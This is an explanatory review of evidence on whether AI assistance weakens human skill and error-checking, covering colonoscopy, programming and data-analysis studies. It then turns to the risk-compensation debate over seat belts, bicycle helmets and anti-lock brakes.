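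The main objection is that other changes during those months could explain the decline. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload may have tired the doctors or left them less time.

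The decline was also uneven. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, so the women account for about two thirds of the shortfall in detections. A group with an unusually high rate in one period tends to have a more typical rate in the next. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the large falls at the two centres that started with the highest rates.

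Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may have lost attention rather than skill. Osmani doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues themselves propose that doctors became less motivated and less focused, which would be a loss of vigilance. They also cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors moved their eyes less when they had AI. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov argue that doctors with AI wait for its markings instead of searching systematically.

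In another letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a less worrying possibility that they call skill reallocation. When software reliably spots growths, doctors may practise spotting them less and spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

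A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
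| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed reliably from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. A loss that disappears once the AI is removed would look more like a habit than a missing skill. But the Norwegian trial did not measure unaided performance during the AI period, so its doctors may have recovered from a loss or never had one.

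The trial is also weak evidence about experienced doctors who rely heavily on AI. Its experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may have paid little attention to it. The results do not rule out a lasting fall of up to about 5 points in their detection rate. Still, the evidence for lost skill in medicine is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the October 2026 review, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

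### Programmers learning something new

Failing to learn a skill can take much less time than losing one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had access to an AI chatbot that could write the complete, correct solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

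The programmers with AI scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those without it, and they were not reliably faster at the tasks. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, which is a skill people need to check code written by AI.

Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more partly because they made more mistakes. The typical programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Some errors were specific to Trio, so fixing them required working out how the library behaves. This suggests that a reliable assistant could lead its user to miss a larger share of errors even if she stays just as vigilant, because she meets fewer of the errors that would have taught her what to look for. However, the experiment did not vary the assistant's reliability, and a programmer with a worse assistant might have learned no more if she handed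 every error back to it.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how programmers had used the AI.

| Use of AI | Programmers | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
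| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 24% |

Programmers who used AI to understand the work scored far better than those who used it to avoid the work. But the groups were tiny. The programmers also chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

Larger experiments show a similar pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain lasted at least a week. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. In another set of trials, with 1,222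 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

AI may also help beginners in medicine. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports, from a retrospective study of six doctors, that training with AI improved their later colonoscopies. With so few doctors, though, differences in talent could easily explain the result.

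### Do experts know where to look?

Expertise can help people check work because they can recognize which parts are likely to be wrong. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals at a technology company, including designers and data scientists, as they used an AI agent for half an hour to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data for the task did not record who had left.

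The researchers chose the task because the agent tended to make a particular mistake. It would invent a stand-in for whether each employee left, calculated from facts about their work, and then train the model to predict it from the same facts. The resulting model looked about 90% accurate but had learned nothing about who actually leaves.

Fifteen participants produced a trained model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of those 11 people noticed, although four were experts in data analysis. Only two participants noticed the problem or deliberately avoided it, and both were data scientists. Someone with their training can recognise that near-perfect accuracy is suspicious, while a novice may take it as a sign of success.

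Participants then spent another half hour without AI, improving a plan and criticising a finished analysis that the researchers had seeded with eight defects. On average, they reported about a third of the defects. They caught 51% of the five that were visible in the text of the plan or analysis, such as leaving non-users out of a study of who uses a software tool, but only 5% of the three that required comparing a claim with the evidence. For example, the correlations were practically zero, and no one reported that the write-up omitted this.

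These participants missed defects even though they had been asked to judge the work, so asking people to review something does not ensure that they find its faults. The results don't show that AI had eroded their skill, because the researchers had not measured it earlier. Ma and colleagues also don't report separate figures for how many of the planted defects experts and novices caught.

In the study, experts understood more of what they had made with the agent than novices did, averaging 51% on questions about their data and model, compared with 22% for novices. The four participants who questioned the agent's work most critically were all experts. One insisted on plotting the data to check whether the agent had described it correctly.

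But three of the eight experts scored zero after leaving most of the work to the agent. One of them had the skill to check the result but had split the job among several AI agents and ran out of time to review it. A designer who distrusted AI did review the agent's output, but she lacked the skill to spot errors and admitted that she could not "really pick out issues".

Understanding the work also took time. Participants who understood their work well completed 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the others. An employer who rewards finished work could therefore discourage the habits that help people catch errors.

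### What workers say about their own thinking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people who use AI at work. Respondents described 936 tasks and said whether they had thought critically about each one and how much effort that took. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Some said they found it hard to improve the AI's answers in fields they did not know well.

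That last point fits the idea that checking takes skill, but the survey did not test anyone's skill. It also can't show whether AI weakened people's judgement or whether people with weaker judgement relied on AI more. Workers may also misjudge how much they check. Ma and colleagues observed 12 novices, seven of whom had described themselves beforehand as more involved in their work with AI than they turned out to be. None had described themselves as less involved. However, they had been describing their usual work, which may differ from the unfamiliar task they were observed doing.

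Microsoft Research interprets the survey as suggesting that people review AI's work less critically when the stakes seem low and more thoroughly when they are high. People who checked only when it was worth their time would do roughly the same, so less critical thinking is not necessarily a loss.

### How fast does skill fade, and does practice restore it?

These studies do not establish how fast skill fades. The Polish decline appeared within about three months, but it may have been a change in attention rather than a loss of skill. Shen and Tamkin found a difference in under an hour, but it was in what people learned rather than what they forgot, and they did not test whether it lasted. Pedersen and colleagues mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues point out that ordinary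 gains in experience over such a long period could hide a loss of skill.

Both letters about the Polish study recommend that doctors regularly practise with the AI switched off, but neither tests whether this works. Doctors at the Polish centres were in effect already doing this. They carried out nearly half of their examinations without AI after its introduction, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If the fall was a real loss of skill, working without AI on alternate days was not enough to prevent it.

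Practicing without AI may do little good if people don't find out about their mistakes. A programmer who misuses Trio usually finds out within seconds because the code fails, but a doctor who overlooks a growth may never learn about it, whether or not the software was on.

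## Do seat belts and helmets make people take more risks?

The studies of AI users measure how often people miss errors, but they don't follow anyone long enough to count the harm from years of ordinary use. Road safety researchers can count such harm because governments record traffic deaths. Since the 1970s they have argued over risk compensation, the idea that people take more risks when they feel better protected, such as by driving faster after putting on a seat belt. In particular, they have argued over whether people take enough extra risk to cancel the benefit of the protection.

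### A partial offset or a complete one?

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, proposed the milder theory in 1975. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) explains that, in this theory, a driver wants to be safe but will trade some safety to arrive sooner or with less effort. A seat belt makes speed less dangerous, so she drives faster. The theory doesn't predict how much of the added safety she gives up. She may give up only a little and still be much safer than before.

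The Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde went further in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (Wilde, 1982), arguing that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on its target level of risk, the amount of risk people accept in exchange for things they want (ILO Encyclopaedia, 2011). In Wilde's theory, people keep comparing the risk they perceive with this target, as a thermostat compares a room's temperature with its setting. A driver who perceives less risk than her target speeds up or brakes later until the two match. The offset should therefore approach 100% for any measure that leaves the target unchanged. Lasting improvements would require changing the target, for example by rewarding drivers who avoid crashes.

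The theory depends on four strong assumptions, described in *Do Safety Measures Really Work?*: people have a straightforward idea of their accident risk, they detect every change in it, they can compensate completely over time, and nothing can stop them from doing so. A driver who has never had a serious crash has little evidence of how her risk is changing, so she is unlikely to detect every change.

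Supporters often cite Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. Deaths and injuries dropped sharply, then returned to their earlier level within about a year. This is good evidence that people take more care when a road feels dangerous, but weaker evidence that they aim for a fixed level of risk. Once drivers had learned the new rule, the roads were about as dangerous as before the switch, so we would expect roughly the old death rate under any theory.

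In *Risk Homeostasis Theory and Traffic Accident Data*, Evans (1986) took the theory to mean that the number of accidents per hour of driving stays about constant whatever happens to cars and roads. He compared the theory with a wide variety of accident records and found all of them incompatible with it. Wilde (1986) replied in *Notes on the Interpretation of Traffic Accident Data* that Evans's seven cases did not justify rejecting the theory, since some of the data were consistent with it and some were wrong.

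Such disputes are hard to settle because the theory is vague. Vrolix reports the safety researcher Rune Elvik's complaint that Wilde did not explain in detail how people set their target or how to measure it. If deaths fall and stay low after a new safety law, a supporter can always suggest that the law lowered the target.

### How deaths outside the car test the theory

Drivers may become more careless after a belt law even if fewer people in cars die, because belts could prevent more deaths than the carelessness causes. Researchers therefore also count deaths among *non-occupants*, meaning pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the car. A driver's belt can affect these people only by changing how she drives, so if belts make drivers careless, more non-occupants should die.

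The size of any rise in pedestrian and cyclist deaths may also indicate how much more risk drivers took. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) cites laboratory evidence that belts prevent 40% to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in crashes. If the figure is 45%, a driver who starts wearing a belt must have 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.82, times as many crashes to face the same risk of death as before. Suppose a law persuades 22% of drivers to buckle up, and they then hit pedestrians and cyclists 1.82 times as often. If those drivers previously caused 22% of pedestrian and cyclist deaths, such deaths would rise by 22% × 82%, or about 18%. A smaller rise would suggest that drivers gave up only part of their extra safety.

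The test has weaknesses. In Cohen and Einav's data, about 5,000 non-occupants died each year in the United States, compared with about 35,000 people in cars, so the estimates for non-occupants are less precise. Researchers also rarely know how many people were walking or cycling, so they could mistake deaths caused by a rise in either for the effect of careless driving. Some careless driving, such as taking a bend too fast on an empty road at night, endangers only people in the car, so the test misses it.

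### Peltzman's result and its critics

Peltzman studied the first American car safety standards, which in the 1960s required seat belts, padded dashboards, energy-absorbing steering columns and other equipment. Engineering studies had implied that deaths would be 20% higher without this equipment. Peltzman used trends from before the rules to predict the death rate without them, accounting for income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers. He found that the actual death rate was no lower than the prediction. He also found more pedestrian deaths and more crashes that damaged property, as his theory would predict. His most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that safety regulation "has not affected the highway death rate".

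This conclusion depends on an accurate prediction. If the predicted death toll was too low, rules that saved thousands of lives would seem to have saved none. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976), which includes Peltzman's reply, argues that Peltzman chose some variables arbitrarily and left out important factors. When Joksch reconstructed the equations, they proved too unstable to use for predictions.

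Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had combined deaths he should have separated. Robertson adjusted Peltzman's model for the involvement of cars and motorcycles, removed some of its indirect measures, and found that regulation had reduced deaths. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found little or no compensating risk-taking.

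Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that drivers offset some of the benefit of car safety rules by taking more risks. Using data up to 1981, they estimated that the rules had led to more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far fewer than the number of lives saved in cars. This supports Peltzman's theory but contradicts his estimate that the extra deaths cancelled out the lives saved.

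Peltzman later called the study "a primitive piece of work" in an interview with Chicago Booth Review (2016), and said he would ask an undergraduate who submitted it to redo it. But he stood by the theory. He said his critics accepted that people respond to safety rules and disputed only how much. He also called it ridiculous to read him as opposing seat belts.

### The British belt law

In 1981, while the British government was considering a seat belt law, the geographer John Adams argued that comparing places with and without such laws gave no convincing evidence that the laws reduced deaths. He also suggested that the laws shifted some injuries from drivers to pedestrians and other road users, who gained nothing from them.

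Britain's seat belt law took effect at the end of January 1983. At Parliament's request, Andrew Harvey and James Durbin analysed monthly casualties from 1969 to 1984. According to Vrolix, they estimated that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They did not rule out risk compensation as the cause of these rises, but warned that other changes could also be responsible.

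Adams later argued that seat belts might not have caused the fall in deaths, because Britain had introduced breath tests for drunk driving at the same time. Breath tests could explain the fall in driver deaths but not the rise in pedestrian deaths, because less drunk driving should have reduced both.

He also compared vehicles the law covered with those it did not. After the law, the covered vehicles accounted for a larger share of the crashes that killed pedestrians and cyclists. This is better evidence than a national trend, since a general increase in walking or cycling should affect both groups of vehicles. But the covered vehicles might have been driven more. When Shannon and Szatmari adjusted for the distance each group travelled, part of the increase disappeared.

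### American states with and without belt laws

Britain introduced its law everywhere at once, so researchers had no unaffected region to compare. American states passed belt laws at different times, starting in December 1984. In 1991, the economist William Evans (no relation to Wilde's critic) and John Graham compared all 50 states from 1975 to 1987. Vrolix reports that they found about 8% fewer deaths among people in cars. They also found that deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists in states with *secondary enforcement*, where police can fine someone for not wearing a belt only if they stopped the car for another reason. They rejected risk homeostasis but saw some evidence of compensation.

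Other economists compared belt use with deaths and reported stronger effects. Cohen and Einav showed that such comparisons can mislead because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. Places with high belt use can therefore have high death rates even if belts save lives. In their own simple comparison, higher belt use also went with more deaths, both inside and outside cars. If belts caused this pattern, wearing one would increase a driver's own risk of dying, which few people on either side of the dispute believed.

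They dealt with this problem by following each state from 1983 to 1997 and using changes in belt laws to estimate the effect of changes in belt use. When states passed their laws depended largely on political schedules, so the timing should have had little to do with how dangerous the roads were. Secondary enforcement raised belt use by about 11 percentage points, and deaths among people in cars fell by about 4%. *Primary enforcement*, which lets police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, raised belt use by about 22 points, and those deaths fell by about 6%.

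Belt use had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside cars, but it may still have had one. In one of the two main models, the best estimate is that for every 100 lives belts saved inside cars, about 13 more people died outside. The margin of error runs from about 13 fewer deaths to about 40 more. Even 40 more deaths would be far from a complete offset, but it would mean that drivers compensated a good deal for the added safety.

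One of Cohen and Einav's results favours Peltzman. When they looked at the laws directly and measured percentage changes in deaths, primary enforcement was associated with a statistically significant rise of almost 9% in non-occupant deaths. The rise disappeared when they measured changes in the number of deaths per mile driven. They concluded that something other than belts was probably responsible. The pattern across states also raises doubts, because they found no rise under secondary enforcement, where Evans and Graham had found one.

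In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. The extra years matter because 21 states moved from secondary to primary enforcement after 1997. They also used a newer method that allows the effects of laws to differ across states and years. Primary enforcement was still associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among people in cars. The effect of secondary enforcement was smaller, and close to zero in some models.

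In their main models, Anderson and colleagues again found no significant change in deaths outside cars. For primary laws up to 2019, they estimated a fall of about 4%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 13%. The rise of almost 9% shrank slightly with the longer data and was no longer statistically significant. But in several models that gave more weight to populous states, deaths outside cars rose when states moved to primary enforcement. The evidence that belt laws save lives is therefore much more consistent than the evidence that they don't harm pedestrians.

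### How much of the benefit do drivers give up?

We can estimate the offset by comparing these results with the fall in deaths we would expect if nobody drove differently. Suppose a state has 700 deaths a year inside cars and 100 outside, the same ratio as in Cohen and Einav's national figures. A primary law raises belt use from 30% to 52%, and wearing a belt reduces the risk of dying in a crash by 45%. If wearers and non-wearers crash equally often, deaths inside cars should fall by about 11%, or 80 a year. The table compares this with several possible outcomes.

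| After a primary belt law | Deaths inside cars | Deaths outside cars | Total | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody drives differently | 620 | 100 | 720 | 0% |
| Deaths inside cars fall 9% | 637 | 100 | 737 | about 20% |
| Deaths inside cars fall 6% | 658 | 100 | 758 | about 50% |
| Deaths inside cars fall 6%, deaths outside rise 9% | 658 | 109 | 767 | about 60% |
| New belt wearers take enough risk to cancel their own gain | 700 | 118 | 818 | about 120% |

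The second row uses the largest fall that Anderson and colleagues found, and the third uses the fall that Cohen and Einav found. The fourth adds the rise in non-occupant deaths that Cohen and Einav could not explain. Even with that rise, the law prevents 33 of 800 deaths. Deaths outside cars would have to rise by 42% to cancel out a 6% fall in deaths inside them.

In the last row, drivers return their own risk to its old level and kill more pedestrians, so the law increases total deaths. Adams feared this outcome, and a strict version of Wilde's theory implies it if drivers try to keep their own risk of death constant. The fall in deaths inside cars is strong evidence against it.

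The offsets of 20% to 60% are probably too high, because the calculation counts the whole gap between belts' expected and actual effects as the result of careless driving. Part of the gap may come from differences in who starts wearing a belt. A chapter on the traffic safety site Science Serving Society explains that a law's effect is harder to predict because wearers and non-wearers don't crash equally often. The most reckless drivers are the least likely to obey a belt law. If the people who obey it seldom crash, their belts will save fewer lives than the calculation assumes, even if they drive as they did before.

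Deaths among people outside the car could help show whether the gap in the third row comes from careless driving or from who wears belts. If careless driving explained the whole gap, new wearers would have to crash about 39% more often, and these deaths would rise by about 9%. They wouldn't rise if the gap came only from who wears belts. The estimates include both a rise of almost 9% and a fall of 4%, and their margins of error overlap widely. Belt laws therefore provide good evidence that compensation is too small to cancel the benefit, but not whether there is any compensation at all.

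These figures measure deaths per mile driven, so they also miss one kind of compensation. If belts led people to drive more, total deaths could stay the same while each mile became safer. Total deaths in the United States were roughly constant from 1983 to 1997 as people drove more, but neither analysis tested whether belts contributed to the extra driving. People would have to drive about 5.5% more because of the law to cancel the gain in the third row.

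### How people drive with a belt on

Death records don't show how people drove, so some researchers have observed drivers directly. *Seat Belt Usage and Risk Taking in Driving Behavior* (1980) reports that on a Detroit freeway, people without belts followed the car ahead more closely than people with belts. This fits the idea that careful people choose to wear belts, but it doesn't rule out compensation, because the belt wearers might have left even more space if they had been unbelted.

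A better comparison comes from Newfoundland, Canada, where belt use rose from 16% to 77% after a belt law. Researchers recorded drivers' speed, following distance, and behaviour at amber lights and when turning left across traffic, both there and in Nova Scotia, which had no belt law at the time. Behaviour changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that Newfoundland's drivers slowed down on expressways. If most of the new wearers had started driving much more dangerously, the researchers should have seen some sign of it.

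Experiments with individual drivers have found more compensation. Wiel Janssen, a Dutch researcher, wanted to know why deaths in the Netherlands had fallen less than expected after its seat belt law. In *Seat Belt Wearing and Driving Behaviour* (Janssen, 1994), people who did not normally wear belts drove along a freeway, once with a belt and once without, in a car that recorded their driving. They also changed lanes twice in quick succession and braked in front of an obstacle. *Automobilist met gordel voelt zich veilig en rijdt onveiliger* (Emous, 1990) reports Janssen's conclusion that feeling safe in a belt makes people drive faster and less safely.

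*Driving safety and safety engineering*, a study from Virginia, helps explain why experiments disagree. It found no sign of compensation when comparing drivers who wore belts with drivers who did not. But drivers who switched from no belt to a belt sped up more than those who made no change or took their belts off. Perhaps people speed up when they feel safer than they did a moment ago, and a belt they always wear no longer makes them feel that way. If so, an experiment that asks people to put on an unfamiliar belt could overstate the long-term effect of a belt law.

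### Do drivers pass helmeted cyclists more closely?

The non-occupant test is less useful for bicycle helmets, because a careless cyclist mostly endangers herself. Researchers have instead looked for changes in behaviour, including other people's. The psychologist Ian Walker rode through two English cities with and without a helmet and measured how much room about 2,500 overtaking vehicles gave him. He reported in 2007 that drivers left 1.2 to 1.3 metres on average, and passed about 8.5 centimetres closer when he wore the helmet.

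If drivers think a helmeted cyclist is safer or more skilled, they may take less care around him. The cyclist would lose some of the helmet's benefit without taking any extra risk. But Walker was the only rider, and he knew when he was wearing the helmet. He adjusted for his distance from the edge of the road, but his riding could have changed in other ways when he wore it.

Jake Olivier and Scott Walter re-analysed Walker's data in 2013 and argued that the sample was large enough to make even a trivial difference statistically significant. When they sorted the passes by whether drivers had left at least one metre, the helmet made no significant difference. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2018), a review that Olivier co-wrote, also reports that close passes were similar with and without the helmet, and that differences appeared mainly at distances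 of more than two metres.

Walker disputed the re-analysis. Sorting distances into two groups discards information, so it could hide a real difference. But close passes matter more for safety than the average distance does. A driver who leaves 2.1 metres instead of 2.2 is unlikely to hit anyone, so even a real average difference may have added little danger.

### Do cyclists ride faster in helmets?

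In Norway, Ross Phillips and colleagues (2011) had 35 cyclists ride 400 metres downhill with and without a helmet. Those who used their own helmets rode more slowly without them and felt less safe. Those who did not normally wear helmets rode at about the same speed either way. Two of the researchers, Aslak Fyhri and Phillips, found the same pattern among 27 cyclists in 2013.

Both groups of researchers thought their results supported risk compensation, but Esmaeilikia and colleagues count those results as evidence against it. They argue that regular wearers slowing down without a helmet doesn't show that new wearers would speed up with one. They are right about new wearers, since neither experiment found any change in people unused to helmets. In a later experiment, published in 2018, people who did not routinely wear helmets did not slow down when they took them off, even after a period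 of getting used to wearing them.

For regular wearers, however, the offset depends on how they ride with a helmet compared with how they would ride without one. Regular wearers in the Norwegian experiments rode more slowly without a helmet, so they may have been taking more risks with one. But they may also have slowed down because riding without their usual helmet felt strange. In that case, the difference would disappear after a few rides without a helmet, and it would be little evidence that helmets encourage risk-taking.

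Antoine Messiah and colleagues (2012) lent out bicycles in Bordeaux and filmed the riders at five places in the city. Men averaged 19.2 kilometres an hour with helmets and 16.8 without, while women rode at similar speeds either way. The researchers attributed the difference among men to risk compensation, but thought it too small to cancel a helmet's benefit.

*Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* (Radun et al., 2018) argues that riding fast may have led the men to wear helmets, rather than the reverse. Nobody had measured the men's speed before they got helmets, so those who started wearing them may already have been faster riders. A man might also wear his helmet on a fast weekend ride but not on a slow ride to work. Men wore helmets in only about 5% of the observations of men, which makes it more likely that the helmeted riders or their trips were unusual. Yet 15 of the 20 publications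 that cited the original study used it as evidence of risk compensation.

The most direct experimental support for compensation is a 2016 laboratory study by Tim Gamble and Walker. They had people wear either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap while playing a computer game in which they inflated a balloon. People in helmets took more risks, even though a helmet could not protect them from anything in the game. If the result is real, wearing protective equipment may make people bolder in general, without their weighing the danger at hand. Esmaeilikia and colleagues object that the game may have nothing to do with cycling. The game also can't show how much more dangerously people would ride in a helmet.

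### What the helmet studies add up to

Esmaeilikia and colleagues found 23 studies of helmets and risky behaviour. By their count, 18 did not support risk compensation, 3 were mixed and 2 supported it. The two supporting studies, Walker's overtaking experiment and the balloon experiment, came from the same laboratory.

This count makes the evidence against compensation look stronger than it is. Eight of the studies used surveys and eight used crash records, and most compared different people instead of following the same people before and after they put on a helmet. Only three, all Norwegian, measured how a cyclist's behaviour changed. Counting the two experiments in which regular helmet wearers slowed down without helmets as mixed would change the totals to 16 against, 5 mixed and 2 in favour.

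In ten of the studies, helmet wearers behaved more safely than other people, for example by being less likely to have been drinking when they crashed. This is evidence that cautious people wear helmets, but it doesn't rule out risk compensation, because a cautious cyclist who becomes a little bolder in a helmet may still ride more safely than the average cyclist without one. In one Australian study of cyclists hit by motor vehicles, helmet wearers were less likely to have ignored a traffic signal, but more likely to have been riding on roads with high speed limits. They may have chosen those roads because they felt protected, or worn helmets because their route was dangerous.

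We can't estimate the offset for helmets as we can for belts, because none of the helmet studies measured how cyclists' crash rates changed once they started wearing helmets. If a helmet prevented half of the head injuries in crashes, a cyclist would have to crash twice as often to have the same risk of head injury as without one. A smaller increase in crashes could still leave her worse off overall, because a helmet doesn't protect her arms or legs. The evidence shows no sign that wearing a helmet doubles a cyclist's crash rate, but it can't rule out a small increase.

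A helmet law in the Australian state of New South Wales provides a rough test of whether people become reckless when they start wearing helmets. After the state made helmets compulsory, the share of cyclists aged 16 or over who wore them rose from 25% in 1990 to 77% in 1991. Observers reported in 1991 that cyclists obeyed traffic rules slightly more often than before. But some people may have stopped cycling because of the law, so the riders observed afterwards were not necessarily the same people.

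## What happened when cars got anti-lock brakes and stability control?

Anti-lock brakes and electronic stability control correct small skids that would otherwise warn a driver that the road is slippery. Seat belts and helmets may make people feel safer, but they don't hide such warnings. A driver who never feels small skids might go too fast for the conditions until she gets into one that the device can't correct. This resembles the worry that users of an AI assistant stop checking its work because they no longer see small errors.

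### What the devices do and what they hide

When a driver brakes too hard, the wheels can lock and the tyres slide. If the front wheels lock, the car keeps going straight however she steers, and if the rear wheels lock, the car can spin. An anti-lock braking system (ABS) detects that a wheel is about to lock, then releases and reapplies that wheel's brake many times a second, so she can brake hard and still steer.

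ABS did very well on test tracks. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) describes 494 straight-line emergency stops with ABS, on surfaces from dry concrete to gravel, in which no vehicle began to spin. ABS shortened stopping distances by 14% on wet asphalt and concrete but lengthened them by 28% on gravel.

Electronic stability control (ESC) compares the course the driver is steering with the car's actual movement. If the car starts to slide, ESC brakes individual wheels or reduces engine power to bring it back on course. ESC can do this before the driver notices any danger, even if she does nothing, whereas anti-lock brakes work only while she is braking.

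Without anti-lock brakes, a driver learns that the road is slippery when a wheel locks during an ordinary stop. Anti-lock brakes prevent that skid, but they also make a noise and shake the pedal, and a driver who knows what this means could take it as the same warning. Stability control can correct a slide in a bend before the driver feels it.

No study appears to have directly tested whether losing these small skids makes drivers less careful. The closest is a test-track experiment by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which varied how much feedback drivers got through the brake pedal when ABS activated. But it measured how drivers reacted in an emergency, not how carefully they drove after months without skids. Other studies compare drivers with and without the device. They can detect a change in driving, but they can't show whether it came from the missing warnings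 or from feeling protected.

### The Munich taxi trial

In the early 1980s, when anti-lock brakes (ABS) were still uncommon, Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without them. They were testing risk homeostasis theory's prediction that drivers would cancel the benefit of ABS by driving less carefully. Random assignment kept the more cautious drivers from choosing the cabs with ABS.

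The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and found no overall difference in crash rates between the two groups. But Evans points out in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that the groups had different types of crashes. The crashes ABS seemed to cause were less severe than those it seemed to prevent, so ABS may have reduced total harm without reducing the number of crashes.

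Aschenbrenner and Biehl also studied the drivers' acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986, and identified six ways the drivers compensated for having ABS. One was paying less attention because they felt safer, which is a loss of vigilance. Another was overestimating how safe they were in certain conditions. This is better evidence of compensation than most of the helmet studies provide, but the researchers observed the behaviour at least two years after the crashes they counted, so it may not explain those crashes.

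ABS can also lead to new crashes without making anyone careless. Evans, who worked for General Motors, used police records from five American states to compare seven of the company's models from the year before they got ABS with the same models a year later. On wet roads, cars with ABS were about 32% less likely to run into the car ahead but about 30% more likely to be hit from behind, since a car that stops sooner leaves the driver behind it less room. The estimates are rough, but if something similar happened in Munich, the extra rear-end crashes would have cancelled part of the benefit however carefully the taxi drivers drove.

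### Fewer crashes, but as many fatal ones

A taxi fleet has too few fatal crashes to show whether ABS saves lives. Kahane and Dang, of NHTSA, examined US national crash records from 1995 to 2007. They did not know how far each car had travelled, so they could not rely on crash counts alone. Instead, they compared crashes that ABS might affect with control crashes that it should hardly affect, such as those in which another vehicle hit a stationary car.

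For example, among versions of some models in which only 7% of cars had ABS, there were 4,784 fatal run-off-road crashes and 5,467 control crashes, a ratio of 0.875. Among versions of the same models in which 88% of cars had ABS, there were 5,435 fatal run-off-road crashes and 5,808 control crashes, a ratio of 0.936. The second ratio is 7% higher, which implies that the ratio would rise by about 9% if every car went from having no ABS to having it. The counts are adjusted for air bags, which many models got at about the same time as ABS.

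| Crashes involving cars | Change with ABS | Margin of error (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 6% fewer | 4% to 8% fewer |
| All fatal crashes | 1% fewer | 4% fewer to 2% more |
| Fatal run-off-road crashes | 9% more | 3% to 15% more |
| Fatal run-off-road crashes on wet, snowy or icy roads | 34% more | 20% to 50% more |
| Fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or animals | 13% fewer | 5% to 20% fewer |
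| Fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet, snowy or icy roads, with the driver at fault | 12% fewer | 3% to 20% fewer |

With ABS, crashes that caused non-fatal injuries fell by about as much as crashes in general, while fatal crashes stayed about level. This resembles the worry about AI, in which small errors disappear and severe ones remain, but ABS did not increase total harm. The mix of fatal crashes also changed. Fewer involved pedestrians or other vehicles on slippery roads, and more involved cars running off the road.

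Evans mentions a study which predicted that severe crashes in Germany would fall by 10% to 15% if every car had ABS. If that prediction also held for fatal crashes in America, a fall of only 1% would mean that at least 90% of the expected gain was missing. If changes in drivers' behaviour explained the whole gap, they would have offset that much of the gain, but Kahane and Dang say they have no convincing explanation for the rise in run-off-road crashes.

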